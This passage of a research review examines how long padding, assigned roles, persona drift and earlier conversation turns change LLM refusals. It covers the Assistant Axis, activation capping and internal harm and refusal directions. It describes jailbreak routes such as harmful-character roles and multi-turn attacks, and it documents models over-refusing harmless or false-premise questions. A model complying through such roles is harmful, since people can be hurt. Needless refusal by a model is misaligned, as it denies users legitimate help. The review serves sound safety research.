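GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose from 5% to 40%, or from about two to about 18 of the 44 tasks, which is too large a rise to be explained by a few odd tasks. However, every model received the same stream of random tokens, and another stream might have produced different rates. The judge was also weak. GPT-4.1-nano labelled refusals for three models, including itself, and the researchers had to use a different judge when judging GPT-5 because GPT-4.1-nano missed refusals that offered a harmless alternative.

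### Lost capability, weakened refusal or confusion

Long padding could change these results in three ways, which predict different patterns.

| Effect of the padding | Refusals of harmful tasks | Harmful tasks completed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model loses the ability to do the task | No rise | Fewer | Fewer |
| Safety training has less influence | Fewer | More | About as many |
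| The model becomes confused and declines | More | Fewer | Fewer, with more refusals |

Lost capability explains much of the fall in GPT-4.1-nano's harm score. If refused tasks score zero, a rise in refusals from 5% to 40% would by itself lower the score by 37%. The score fell by about two thirds, so the agent must also have done about half as well on the tasks it didn't refuse. Its score on harmless tasks halved too.

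Random tokens give a model no reason to judge a task more harmful, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. Confusion is a plausible cause. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, but it performed even worse and scored about the same on harmful and harmless tasks.

With longer padding, Grok 4 Fast's compliance rate rose from about 20% to somewhere between 60% and 90%, while its harm score collapsed. An agent that has lost track of its task may neither carry it out nor refuse it. Weakened refusal is a more plausible explanation at shorter lengths, because refusals began to fall after 5,000 tokens, well before the harm score collapsed. But weaker refusals should have raised the harm score, and at those lengths it stayed close to its level without padding.

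DeepSeek-V3.1 comes closest to the pattern we would expect if padding weakened refusal. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly fewer harmful tasks, completed more of them, and lost little of its ability on harmless ones. But refusals rose again as the padding approached the model's context limit.

### Padding before the task

Hadeliya and colleagues also tried padding between the system prompt and the task, the arrangement relevant to early words. For this position they published only harm scores, for GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast with random tokens. The scores fell more slowly than with padding after the task. A higher harm score could mean that the agent kept more of its ability, refused less often, or both, so without refusal rates the experiment doesn't show whether a long text before a harmful request changes refusals.

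The researchers suggest that the agents did better because the task stayed close to where they started work. Dai and Patel's harmful examples likewise had the most influence when they came right before the request.

Tests with harmless questions provide better evidence about the effect of irrelevant text early in a prompt. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. Average accuracy barely changed, and for GPT-5.5 the change was at most 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark. Accuracy on individual questions changed much more, in both directions. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points on average but 26 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions, after a correction for random variation between answers. Even ten tokens of made-up words had some effect.

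The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.00 on that benchmark. Questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong tended to change more, but the correlation was modest (0.21) and didn't predict the direction of the change. This pattern also held in log-odds, so it doesn't arise just because probabilities near 50% have more room to move.

A borderline harmful request resembles those uncertain questions. If refusals change in the same way, the overall compliance rate could stay the same even as the model complies more often with some requests and less often with others. A study of priming should therefore report the change for each request as well as the average.

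Zhang and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model through its training and found that supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation both made its answers less stable. But in Dai and Patel's larger OLMo model, harmless demonstrations stopped affecting refusals after preference optimisation, so resistance to one kind of context doesn't seem to guarantee resistance to another.

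GPT-5.4 was much more stable when it wrote out some reasoning, but irrelevant text can reduce how much a model reasons. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models reasoned more briefly about the same maths problems when the context changed. Qwen3-32B mentioned the long irrelevant text only to dismiss it, and showed no sign of misunderstanding the problem. A model could likewise reason less about whether a request is harmful, even if it recognised that the earlier text was irrelevant.

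### Declining to answer harmless questions

Long contexts can lead models to refuse harmless questions. For *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) generated a description of a fictional universe and gave models between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of it. Some questions contained a false premise. For example, one asked whether a star is 500,000 kilometres wide when the text gives 412,000. A model could correct the error, agree with it or decline to answer. The table shows how often models declined, out of 240 answers to 20 questions at each length.

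| Model | 2,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 70.4% | 89.6% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 12.5% | 36.2% | not tested |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 8.8% | 15.4% | not tested |

The rise was steep in the Claude models but uneven, and Gemini declined more often at 256,000 tokens (35.0%) than at 512,000. Agreement with the false premise stayed rare. Eliav also repeated a fixed set of questions at every length, and the rise appeared there too, so differences in the questions can't explain the overall rise.

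The long text was relevant, since it contained the answers, and these are not safety refusals. The results still show how misleading a refusal count can be. At 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of ordinary questions about the text correctly, yet Haiku declined 70% of questions with a false premise. An inability to find facts in the text therefore doesn't fully explain the refusals. Eliav suggests that training against confident errors may have taught models to decline when they are unsure, and proposes testing this by comparing base models with their post-trained versions.

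Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, give an example in which they inserted 25,000 blank spaces between a simple algebra problem and the question about it. The model correctly worked out that x2 = x1 = 100, then said it couldn't answer without the value of x2. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, found that four leading models gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers during long online searches, long before their contexts were full. A judge given only the reply "I can't help with this" can't distinguish such failures from a refusal based on harm.

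### Attention sinks

One possible reason to expect early words to matter is that models pay so much attention to the beginning of a text. For each token, an attention head divides its attention among that token and the ones before it, in shares that add up to 1. Its output is

α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ,

where αⱼ is the share that token j receives and vⱼ, its value vector, is what the head takes from it.

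*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that the first token often receives more than half of the total attention in texts of 4,096 tokens. In Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the marker that opens the text, according to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025). Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

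A sink is useful because a head's attention shares have to add up to 1, even when no token is relevant to that head. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it attends to the opening marker, whose value vector is very small, so the head adds almost nothing to the model's activations.

A token can therefore receive a large share of a head's attention and still have little influence on its output. Suppose the first token receives 80% of the attention and has a value vector of length 0.05, while a later word receives 5% and has a value vector of length 2. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.04 to the output, and the later word contributes one of length 0.10 with one sixteenth of the attention. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also found that the first token has unusually small value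 vectors.

The sink may limit the influence of other early words. Barbero and colleagues replaced one word in a text, such as "greatest" with "best", and measured how far the change spread through Gemma's activations. It spread much further when they removed the opening marker. They argue that attention to the marker leaves less for the other tokens, so the model mixes less information between them. But removing the marker could disrupt the model in other ways.

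Not everyone considers sinks inert. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites an argument that they hold global information that shapes the output. However, *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token never receives information from later tokens, though they can all attend to it. If the kitchen and records office conversations open with the same marker, its activations are therefore identical in both. Any effect of the paragraph has to pass through the paragraph's own tokens or the ones after it.

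### How well models use distant text

The amount of attention a relevant token receives is a better guide to its influence. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) hid a sentence giving a secret code for a noun, such as "river", in contexts of up to 32,768 tokens, and asked five small open models for the code. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time at every length from 8,000 tokens up. With similar sentences about other codes in the same positions, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of the drop came from sentences that gave a different code for the same noun.

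The formula for attention explains why this could happen. A token with score s receives a share of attention proportional to eˢ. If the relevant token scores 10 and 30,000 filler tokens score −3 each, the relevant token still gets 94% of the attention. Adding a second token that also scores 10 reduces this to 48%. Across the five models, attention to the correct sentence accounted for 35–58% of the variation in the models' errors, compared with 2–8% for length. Liu didn't change the attention directly, so this correlation does not establish the cause.

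Du and colleagues concluded that length alone lowers accuracy, partly because accuracy fell even when they hid the padding from the model's attention but kept the distance it created. Liu found that hiding neutral filler this way lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points at the longest length, whereas the same filler did not lower it when visible. The artificial gap may therefore cause the drop. But visible blank space also lowered accuracy on exam questions in both studies, so length can affect reasoning even if it hardly affects finding a fact.

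The strongest current models find distant text very reliably. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that on a test with eight hidden items, the model scored 100.0% in contexts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% in contexts of up to a million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8%.

Some models have more trouble using information in a long context than finding it. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) asked models whether a chain of citations connected two papers, and stated every link in the context. When the chain contained 16 or 32 papers, GPT-5.6 models did no better than guessing and mostly answered "no". *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and a model built for choosing between fixed options all became less accurate as the context grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. All three made the least use of evidence in the middle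 of the context.

A paragraph at the very start of a conversation is therefore fairly easy to retrieve, and a few questions about train times are unlikely to stop a current model from retrieving it. But these tests measure whether a model can use a fact when the question requires it. The fraud request doesn't require anything from the kitchen paragraph, so a model might be able to retrieve every word of it without any of them affecting its refusal.

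## A role assigned in the first turn

Asking a model to play a character is a much stronger cue than filling its context with random tokens, and can lead it to answer questions it would normally refuse. Lu and colleagues studied this effect in January 2026 by measuring how far a conversation had moved a model from its default assistant persona. Their results suggest that early text could make a model less likely to refuse by changing which character it is playing, even if the text mentions nothing harmful.

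### From 275 roles to one direction

The researchers used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, open models that answered without written reasoning. They drew up 275 roles with another model's help, from editor and consultant to jester and ghost, and wrote five system messages for each. The models answered the same 240 questions under every message, which gave 1,200 answers per role. The researchers discarded answers that didn't play the role well enough, then averaged the middle layer's activations over all the tokens in the remaining answers to get what they call a role vector.

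They also had the models answer the questions as themselves. They then subtracted the average role vector from the average activations of these default answers to get the Assistant Axis, using only role vectors from answers that stayed fully in character. A higher position along the axis means a more assistant-like reply.

This kind of subtraction always produces some direction, whether or not that direction is important in the model. Lu and colleagues therefore also looked for the direction along which the role vectors differ most. In all three models, it ran from unconventional or fantastical characters, such as tricksters and ghosts, to characters like reviewers and analysts, with the default assistant near the reviewers' end. The cosine similarity between this direction and the Assistant Axis, on a scale from −1 to 1, was above 0.71 in the middle layer. The characters these models play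 therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

The axis is only one way to summarize a persona. *Many Are My Names* (2026) computes a similar direction but uses it only as a measuring scale and does not treat it as the only direction for the assistant persona.

### Steering along the axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour by giving the models 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. The models often played these roles while still saying that they were AIs. Steering the models away from the assistant made them claim more often to be the character. Qwen invented birthplaces and years of work experience, and very strong steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

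A second test used 1,100 pairs, each with a harmful character and a question that invited a harmful answer. The models gave harmful answers to 65.3% to 88.5% of these pairs, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received only the question, a rise of at least 3.7 in log-odds. Steering the models towards the assistant reduced harmful answers considerably, and steering them away from it increased harmful answers slightly.

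In most of the improved answers, the models engaged with the question but redirected it towards something harmless instead of refusing. A judge that only detects refusals, like the one Dai and Patel used, would have missed most of the improvement.

### A role, an unrelated question and a harmful question

The characters in that test were written to be harmful, and the harmful question came immediately. A two-turn experiment is more like the kitchen conversation because it used all 275 roles, most of them harmless, and put an unrelated exchange before the harmful question.

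Lu and colleagues combined each role with ten questions unrelated to the role or the later request, which gave 2,750 first turns. Qwen 3 32B answered each question in character, and the researchers recorded where its answer lay on the Assistant Axis. They then followed each first turn with each of 440 harmful questions in separate conversations, 1.21 million in all. For every first turn, they calculated the share of the 440 questions that received a harmful answer.

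Harmful answers were more frequent when the first answer was less assistant-like. The published correlations range from 0.39 to 0.52, so how assistant-like the first answer was accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The 2,750 first turns are not independent, since ten of them share each role. But even if they were worth only 275 observations, one per role, a correlation of 0.39 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.28 to 0.49.

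First answers near the assistant's end of the axis were very rarely followed by harmful ones, while the results for distant characters varied widely. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. The system message for the angel described a guardian of pure benevolence, according to a summary of the research by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Leaving the assistant persona seems to make harmful answers possible, and the character that replaces it then determines how likely they are.

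The experiment doesn't show that the first turn has a lasting influence of its own. The role was in the system message, so it still applied when the harmful question arrived, and the model may have just kept following it. The role could also have affected both measurements separately. A demon, for example, is both unlike an assistant and willing to do harm, so the two measurements would correlate even if the position on the axis had no effect on the second answer.

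Comparing the ten unrelated questions within one role would avoid this problem, because the instruction stays the same and only the harmless question changes. If the questions that moved the model further from the assistant were followed by more harmful answers, that would be evidence that innocuous early text affects compliance. But Lu and colleagues report the correlation across all first turns, which mixes differences between roles with differences between questions.

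The wording of the harmful questions may also enlarge the effect. The questions come from a collection written for harmful characters, and some ask how the model itself commits a crime. A model playing a character can invent a criminal history to answer these, but the default assistant has none. An ordinary request for help with fraud doesn't depend on the model having a past, so a role might affect compliance less.

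### Persona drift in longer conversations

A model can also move away from its assistant persona without being assigned a role, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had three other models play human users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI. Each combination of model and simulated user produced 100 conversations per subject. The models under test received no system message.

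The three models stayed within the assistant's normal range in coding conversations but drifted well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones, whichever model played the user. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing tasks, probably because users asked for particular creative voices, and Llama drifted most in discussions of whether AI has subjective experience.

Real users might cause less drift. The simulated users were told their purpose was to bring out interesting persona behaviour, which could have encouraged them to push harder than most people would. The researchers read the transcripts to check that they seemed natural, but suggest repeating the experiment with human users.

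To find out which messages caused the drift, the researchers converted 15,000 user messages per model into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then tested how well these predicted the model's position on the axis in its next reply. Messages that revealed emotional distress or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature led to the least assistant-like replies. Requests for editing, technical explanations and practical advice kept its replies assistant-like.

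By this measure, both invented conversations should keep the model close to its default persona. Correcting a paragraph's spelling is an editing task whether the paragraph describes a kitchen or a records office, and the questions about train times are practical. The axis therefore gives little reason to expect compliance to differ between the two.

### How much the latest message explains

The same analysis contains the strongest evidence against a lasting influence of early turns. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message, not on its previous position.

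The figure of 10% adds little support for that conclusion, because a change between two replies also depends on the message before the earlier reply. If the latest message explained 65% of the variation in position, earlier turns had no influence, and the effects of neighbouring messages correlated at 0.55 because they share a subject, the latest message would explain only about 10% of the variation in the change. A model that did carry its position from turn to turn could produce an equally low figure.

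Earlier turns can also affect the model by changing what the user writes next. A user who receives a sympathetic answer may reveal more in the next message, which then moves the model further from the assistant. The analysis would attribute this movement to the new message, though the earlier answer helped cause it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that user messages depend on the conversation so far. The latest message also leaves 23% to 47% of the variation in position unexplained, and earlier turns could explain some of that.

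In the kitchen experiment, the user sends the same messages after the first paragraph in both conversations, so differences in the user's later messages can't explain any effect of the paragraph. The effect could still come from the model's replies, or directly from the paragraph, which remains in the context. A better test of persistence would be to give a model the same final message after different earlier turns and measure the model's position on the axis.

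In one example from Lu and colleagues, an early role lost some of its influence. The first message told Qwen to play a broker who helps people trade on inside information, and Qwen then answered several unethical questions. After several requests for ordinary explanations, its position returned to the assistant's normal range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the runs. The role was therefore still affecting some answers, unless Qwen would have complied that often without it. This is only one conversation, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues found a similar return to the default in their much longer dialogues. By the end, the models' answers had 41% fewer of the word patterns that distinguished them from answers given without a role. All of those dialogues fit within the models' context limits, so the fading was not caused by the instructions being cut off.

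### Activation capping

A correlation between position and harmful answers leaves open whether the position matters. Activation capping tests this by preventing the model from moving too far from the assistant. At each chosen layer, Lu and colleagues replaced the activations h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to a length of 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of the activations h along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the position to 5. Ordinary steering would push the activations by the same amount in both cases.

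The researchers set τ close to the average for the default assistant and applied the cap to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On the 1,100 pairs of harmful characters and questions, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary puts the reduction at roughly 50%. The larger figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the layers and the cap by comparing results on these same prompts.

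Capping strengthens the causal case because it changes only the activations and leaves the text the same. If the position on the axis were just a by-product of playing a harmful character, correcting it should not have made the answers safer. But the position does not fully explain the harmful answers. A 60% reduction from a starting rate between 65.3% and 88.5% leaves about 26% to 35% of the answers harmful, far more than the models gave without a role.

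The researchers also replayed conversations in which drifting models had encouraged a simulated user's delusions or suicidal thoughts. With capping, the models responded more cautiously to the same messages. These were individual conversations, so they illustrate the method but don't establish how often it works.

These tests don't isolate the effect of an early turn, because the cap applied to every token, including those in the harmful question and the reply. Researchers could cap the activations only during the first turn of the two-turn experiment. If harmful answers still became less common, the position during the first turn would have affected what the model did later.

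### Milder cues than a role

Even a harmless role is an instruction about how to behave, not an innocuous word. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested a milder cue. Some prompts began with a short self-description by the user, who works as a project coordinator, reads, watches films and sometimes travels, followed in the same message by a harmful task for an agent. The tasks were the 176 versions in the AgentHarm benchmark, which Hadeliya and colleagues also used. A third condition added a sentence in which the user mentioned having a mental health condition.

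| Refusals of harmful tasks | No description | Description | Description and mental health sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 47.7% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.9% | 52.8% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.3% | 50.0% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.2% | 38.1% | 43.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.6% | 90.3% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.3% | 94.9% | 95.5% |

The description raised refusals in all six models, by 0.1 to 0.4 in log-odds. That was one extra refusal in Opus and 16 in DeepSeek. This is one of the closest experiments to the kitchen example, because the description contains nothing harmful and no instruction about how to behave, and the experiment measures refusals, the outcome of interest here. But it tested only one wording, placed directly before the task, and compared it with no text at all, so any other introduction might have had the same effect.

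The mental health sentence is better controlled, because the prompts with and without it are otherwise identical. Adding it raised refusals further in five of the six models, though the increase was usually modest and not always significant after correction for multiple tests. In a smaller check on three models, sentences about a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect.

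These models became more cautious in general, not just about harm. The description raised Opus's refusals of harmless tasks from 27.8% to 38.1%, a larger change in log-odds than for harmful tasks. The results don't fit a simple account in which personal disclosure makes a model more compliant by moving it away from its assistant role. However, Yildirim did not measure activations, and one sentence before a task is very different from a long conversation about distress.

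Ordinary work can also change a model's manner, although Lu and colleagues found it stable in coding conversations. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took real sessions in which an agent had coded with a programmer for hours, and interrupted copies of them with an unrelated question. They compared the answers with those given after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. A model asked about its favourite programming language might choose Python after the real session but say it has no preferences after the filler.

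A judge scored how closely each answer kept to the usual assistant manner, from 0 to 3. After one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after filler. The drop was often present at the earliest point tested and did not grow steadily. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be this kind of work in general rather than a particular early event. In a later extension, the gap was 1.2 points for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

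The size of the shift is uncertain because five judges disagreed about its average across all 57 sessions, and some put it in the opposite direction. The result also need not contradict the earlier finding about coding. Lu and colleagues measured the models while they were answering coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues switched to a personal question first, and the latest message strongly influences the persona. Ding and colleagues' experiment shows that innocuous text can affect an unrelated answer even when the control is the same length, but a model saying it likes Python does not show that it has become more willing to help with fraud.

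## How earlier turns affect the model's internal signs of harm and refusal

An earlier turn could change parts of a model's internal state besides its persona. Researchers have found separate signals for how harmful a request is and for whether the model is about to refuse it. In conversations that build up to a harmful request, the harm signal becomes easier to detect as they proceed, but it is only weakly related to whether the model complies. Much less evidence exists on how innocuous turns affect either signal.

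### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction in the activations that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They compared average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the markers the chat software inserts between the user's message and the reply. This gave one candidate direction for every layer and marker, and they kept the one that best controlled refusals of further instructions. When they added this direction to Gemma 7B's activations, the model refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

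*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals based on safety and on a lack of ability, and found that they did not share a single direction. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

The original method also does not establish what the direction represents. Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful instructions and answer nearly all harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages could reflect harm, refusal or a mixture of both.

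### Separate signals at separate tokens

To separate harm from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, also studied cases where models mistakenly answered a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, a marker that precedes the reply.

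When the model answered a harmful instruction, its representation of that instruction resembled those of other harmful instructions at the end of the instruction, but resembled those of answered harmless instructions at the end of the prompt. When the model wrongly refused a harmless instruction, its representation resembled those of other harmless instructions at the end of the instruction, but resembled those of other refused instructions at the end of the prompt. A model can therefore represent a request as harmless and still refuse it.

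In a post about the work, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues raise the objection that the activations at the end of the prompt might still represent harm, with the model misclassifying some instructions by that point. They tested this by steering models with the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction. Adding either one made models refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two. They then followed each harmless instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left it at "No".

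This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but it comes from Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, which are now old. The directions are still connected, since making an instruction look more harmful makes the model refuse it.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied the connection between harm and refusal in the newer OLMo-3-7B by swapping parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests. Swapping a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as swapping a wider set of directions for moral content, but the model's moral judgements changed more as the set grew. About three quarters of what determined refusal lay outside this moral content, so other influences, possibly including earlier text, could also affect it. The pattern may not hold across models, because refusals in a Llama model did depend on broader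 moral content.

### Measuring harm over several turns

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, applied the same approach to conversations. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with conversations that another model had written to lead towards a harmful or a harmless goal. Each target model received four versions of the context:

- the whole conversation up to a given turn
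- only the latest user message
- the original request after harmless filler turns, matched to a real conversation in number and length
- the whole conversation merged into one user message

The researchers computed harmfulness directions from 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals, paired by topic so that the subtraction would cancel out the topic and leave the difference in harm. They then tested the directions on 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from another collection.

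Their main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful requests score 5 and 3, and two harmless ones score 4 and 1. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every harmful example scores above every harmless one.

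AUROC rose from early to late turns, especially for the direction computed from the final turns of conversations. It was generally higher for the whole conversation than for the latest message alone or the merged version. The signal was clearest in the middle and later layers. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these conversations don't work by preventing the model from detecting harm.

Part of the rise occurs simply because later messages tend to state the harmful goal more openly, as the researchers acknowledge, and because a direction computed from final turns should work best on late turns. The harmless and harmful test goals also differed in subject. Many of the harmless ones were everyday questions, such as how to roast a turkey, so vocabulary alone could have separated them from requests about drugs or weapons.

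### Comparing harm with refusal

Husieva and Alvarez also computed an outcome direction from activations at the marker that ends the user's turn. They took the average activations in conversations where the model complied and subtracted the average from those where it refused or gave little harmful help. This direction was less consistent than the harmfulness direction, and the cosine similarity between the two was low.

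The outcome direction measures refusal only indirectly, because a judge scored the final reply for harmful content. A vague or useless answer could therefore count as a failure, just as a clear refusal would. The two directions also came from different tokens, which could reduce their similarity even if harm and refusal were closely linked.

A low cosine similarity is also more informative when researchers report a baseline, meaning the values that unrelated directions would give. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations at the marker before the reply consist of thousands of numbers but vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. With so few dimensions, unrelated directions can look fairly similar. In OLMo-3, the refusal and moral judgement directions had a similarity of 0.10, while chance alone could produce values up to about 0.41.

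### What the harmless filler shows

The filler condition is most relevant to innocuous early text. The harmfulness direction computed after filler turns behaved much like the one computed from single requests. In early layers, both varied more and worked less well than the direction computed from complete conversations. The clearer harm signal in complete conversations therefore seems to come from the content of the earlier turns, not from their number or length.

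This doesn't show that filler leaves refusals unchanged. Both the harmful and the harmless requests followed filler, so if the filler had lowered both sets of scores by the same amount, the AUROC would have stayed the same. The filler also served as a neutral control, so the comparison can't show whether welcoming and guarded words have different effects.

*ALTSTEER* measured the refusal signal more directly, by averaging the similarity between the activations and the refusal direction over all layers of Llama-3.1-8B. After a harmless exchange on the same topic, the share of requests with a positive signal fell from 94% to 88% in one set of 100 requests and from 92% to 91% in the other set. The signal could also have weakened substantially in requests where it stayed positive, which these shares would not show.

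The drop also contrasts with Jordan's finding that all nine models complied less with a request for a critical opinion when a harmless question came before it. The models and requests were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason to measure the internal signal and the refusals in the same experiment.

### Why a harmful reply can look benign

An earlier study seems to point the other way. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, examined five conversations in which Llama-3-8B and a version with extra safety training had both eventually given a harmful answer. They kept that answer fixed and varied how many preceding turns the model received. With more turns, a classifier labelled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. The largest drop usually came when they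 added just one earlier exchange.

The answer was kept fixed, so any change in its activations must have come from the context. Merging the conversation into one user message made almost no difference, so the effect didn't depend on which speaker had written the earlier text. When the researchers stopped the model from attending to its own earlier replies, the answer looked more harmful in some conversations but changed little in others.

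The researchers trained the classifier on single exchanges, where it was more than 99% accurate. That figure may be too high because they split individual tokens at random between training and testing, so tokens from the same reply could appear in both sets. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it is hard to know whether the classifier detects harmfulness or some other difference between single exchanges and long conversations.

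The two studies' results may differ because Husieva and Alvarez measured harm at the end of the user's message, while Bullwinkel and colleagues measured it in the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the markers introducing an assistant's turn carry a much clearer harm signal than the last token of the reply so far. The later in a reply researchers inserted these markers, the clearer the signal became. A model's internal state could therefore contain a strong sign of harm that is hard to detect in the words of its reply.

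Bullwinkel and colleagues also chose only five conversations, all of which ended in a harmful answer, whereas Husieva and Alvarez used a much larger set that included failed attempts. Whatever normally makes the model refuse is probably unusually weak in conversations chosen because it complied.

The two measures could even give different results on the same activations. Suppose that, without earlier turns, harmful requests score 8 and harmless ones score 2, and a classifier labels anything above 5 as harmful. If a long conversation lowers all the scores by 5, the harmful requests score 3 and the harmless ones −3. The classifier then labels both as harmless, but the AUROC is still 1.

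Both studies measured activations that accompany compliance, but neither changed the harm signal to see whether compliance would change, so neither establishes a cause. The earlier turns that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied were about the subject of the harmful request, so we can't infer from their result what an unrelated paragraph would do.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A direction found on isolated questions may not keep its meaning in a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes/no questions. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. By the end, false answers to questions on that subject scored as true along this direction, and true ones as false.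 In some cases, the same steering had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

The direction stayed roughly stable for general science questions, and stories changed it much less than conversations in which the model seemed to have taken a position itself. This is mildly reassuring for the kitchen experiment, because its paragraph is unrelated to fraud and doesn't require the assistant to take a position. Researchers should still check that the harmfulness direction separates known harmful and harmless requests after each paragraph before they use it to measure the prime's effect.

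### Harmless requests with alarming words

Alarming words can also make a model refuse a harmless request, such as explaining how to "blow up" a balloon. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the model may represent such a request as harmless and refuse it anyway.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced part of the problem to fixed phrases in training data, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request". They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary exchanges and 256 refusals, and varied only how the refusals were written. In the table, the harmless requests sound dangerous, and the two figures for harmful requests come from different benchmarks.

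| Refusals in the training data | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless answered | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answered | Mistral-7B: harmless answered | Mistral-7B: harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, then explanation | 39% | 2%, 2% | 49% | 1%, 0% |
| Explanation, then fixed phrase | 60% | 2%, 4% | 60% | 3%, 2% |
| Fixed phrase only | 48% | 3%, 2% | 56% | 5%, 1% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 2%, 6% | 75% | 4%, 6% |

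Removing the fixed phrase or moving it to the end greatly reduced false refusals. Explanations that named the dangerous action worked better than general ones about "this kind of behavior". Kim and Kim suggest that a phrase repeated across many refusals becomes linked to superficial features of the requests, such as individual words, while an explanation depends more on what the user wants.

The models may also have become more willing to answer in general. For Mistral, switching to explanations alone roughly tripled the odds of answering a harmless request and quadrupled the odds of answering a harmful one on the first benchmark, from 1% to 4%. The evidence that training helped the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones is better for Llama, whose compliance on that benchmark stayed at 2%. Rates this low are hard to compare precisely, and 256 refusals are a very small amount of safety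 training.

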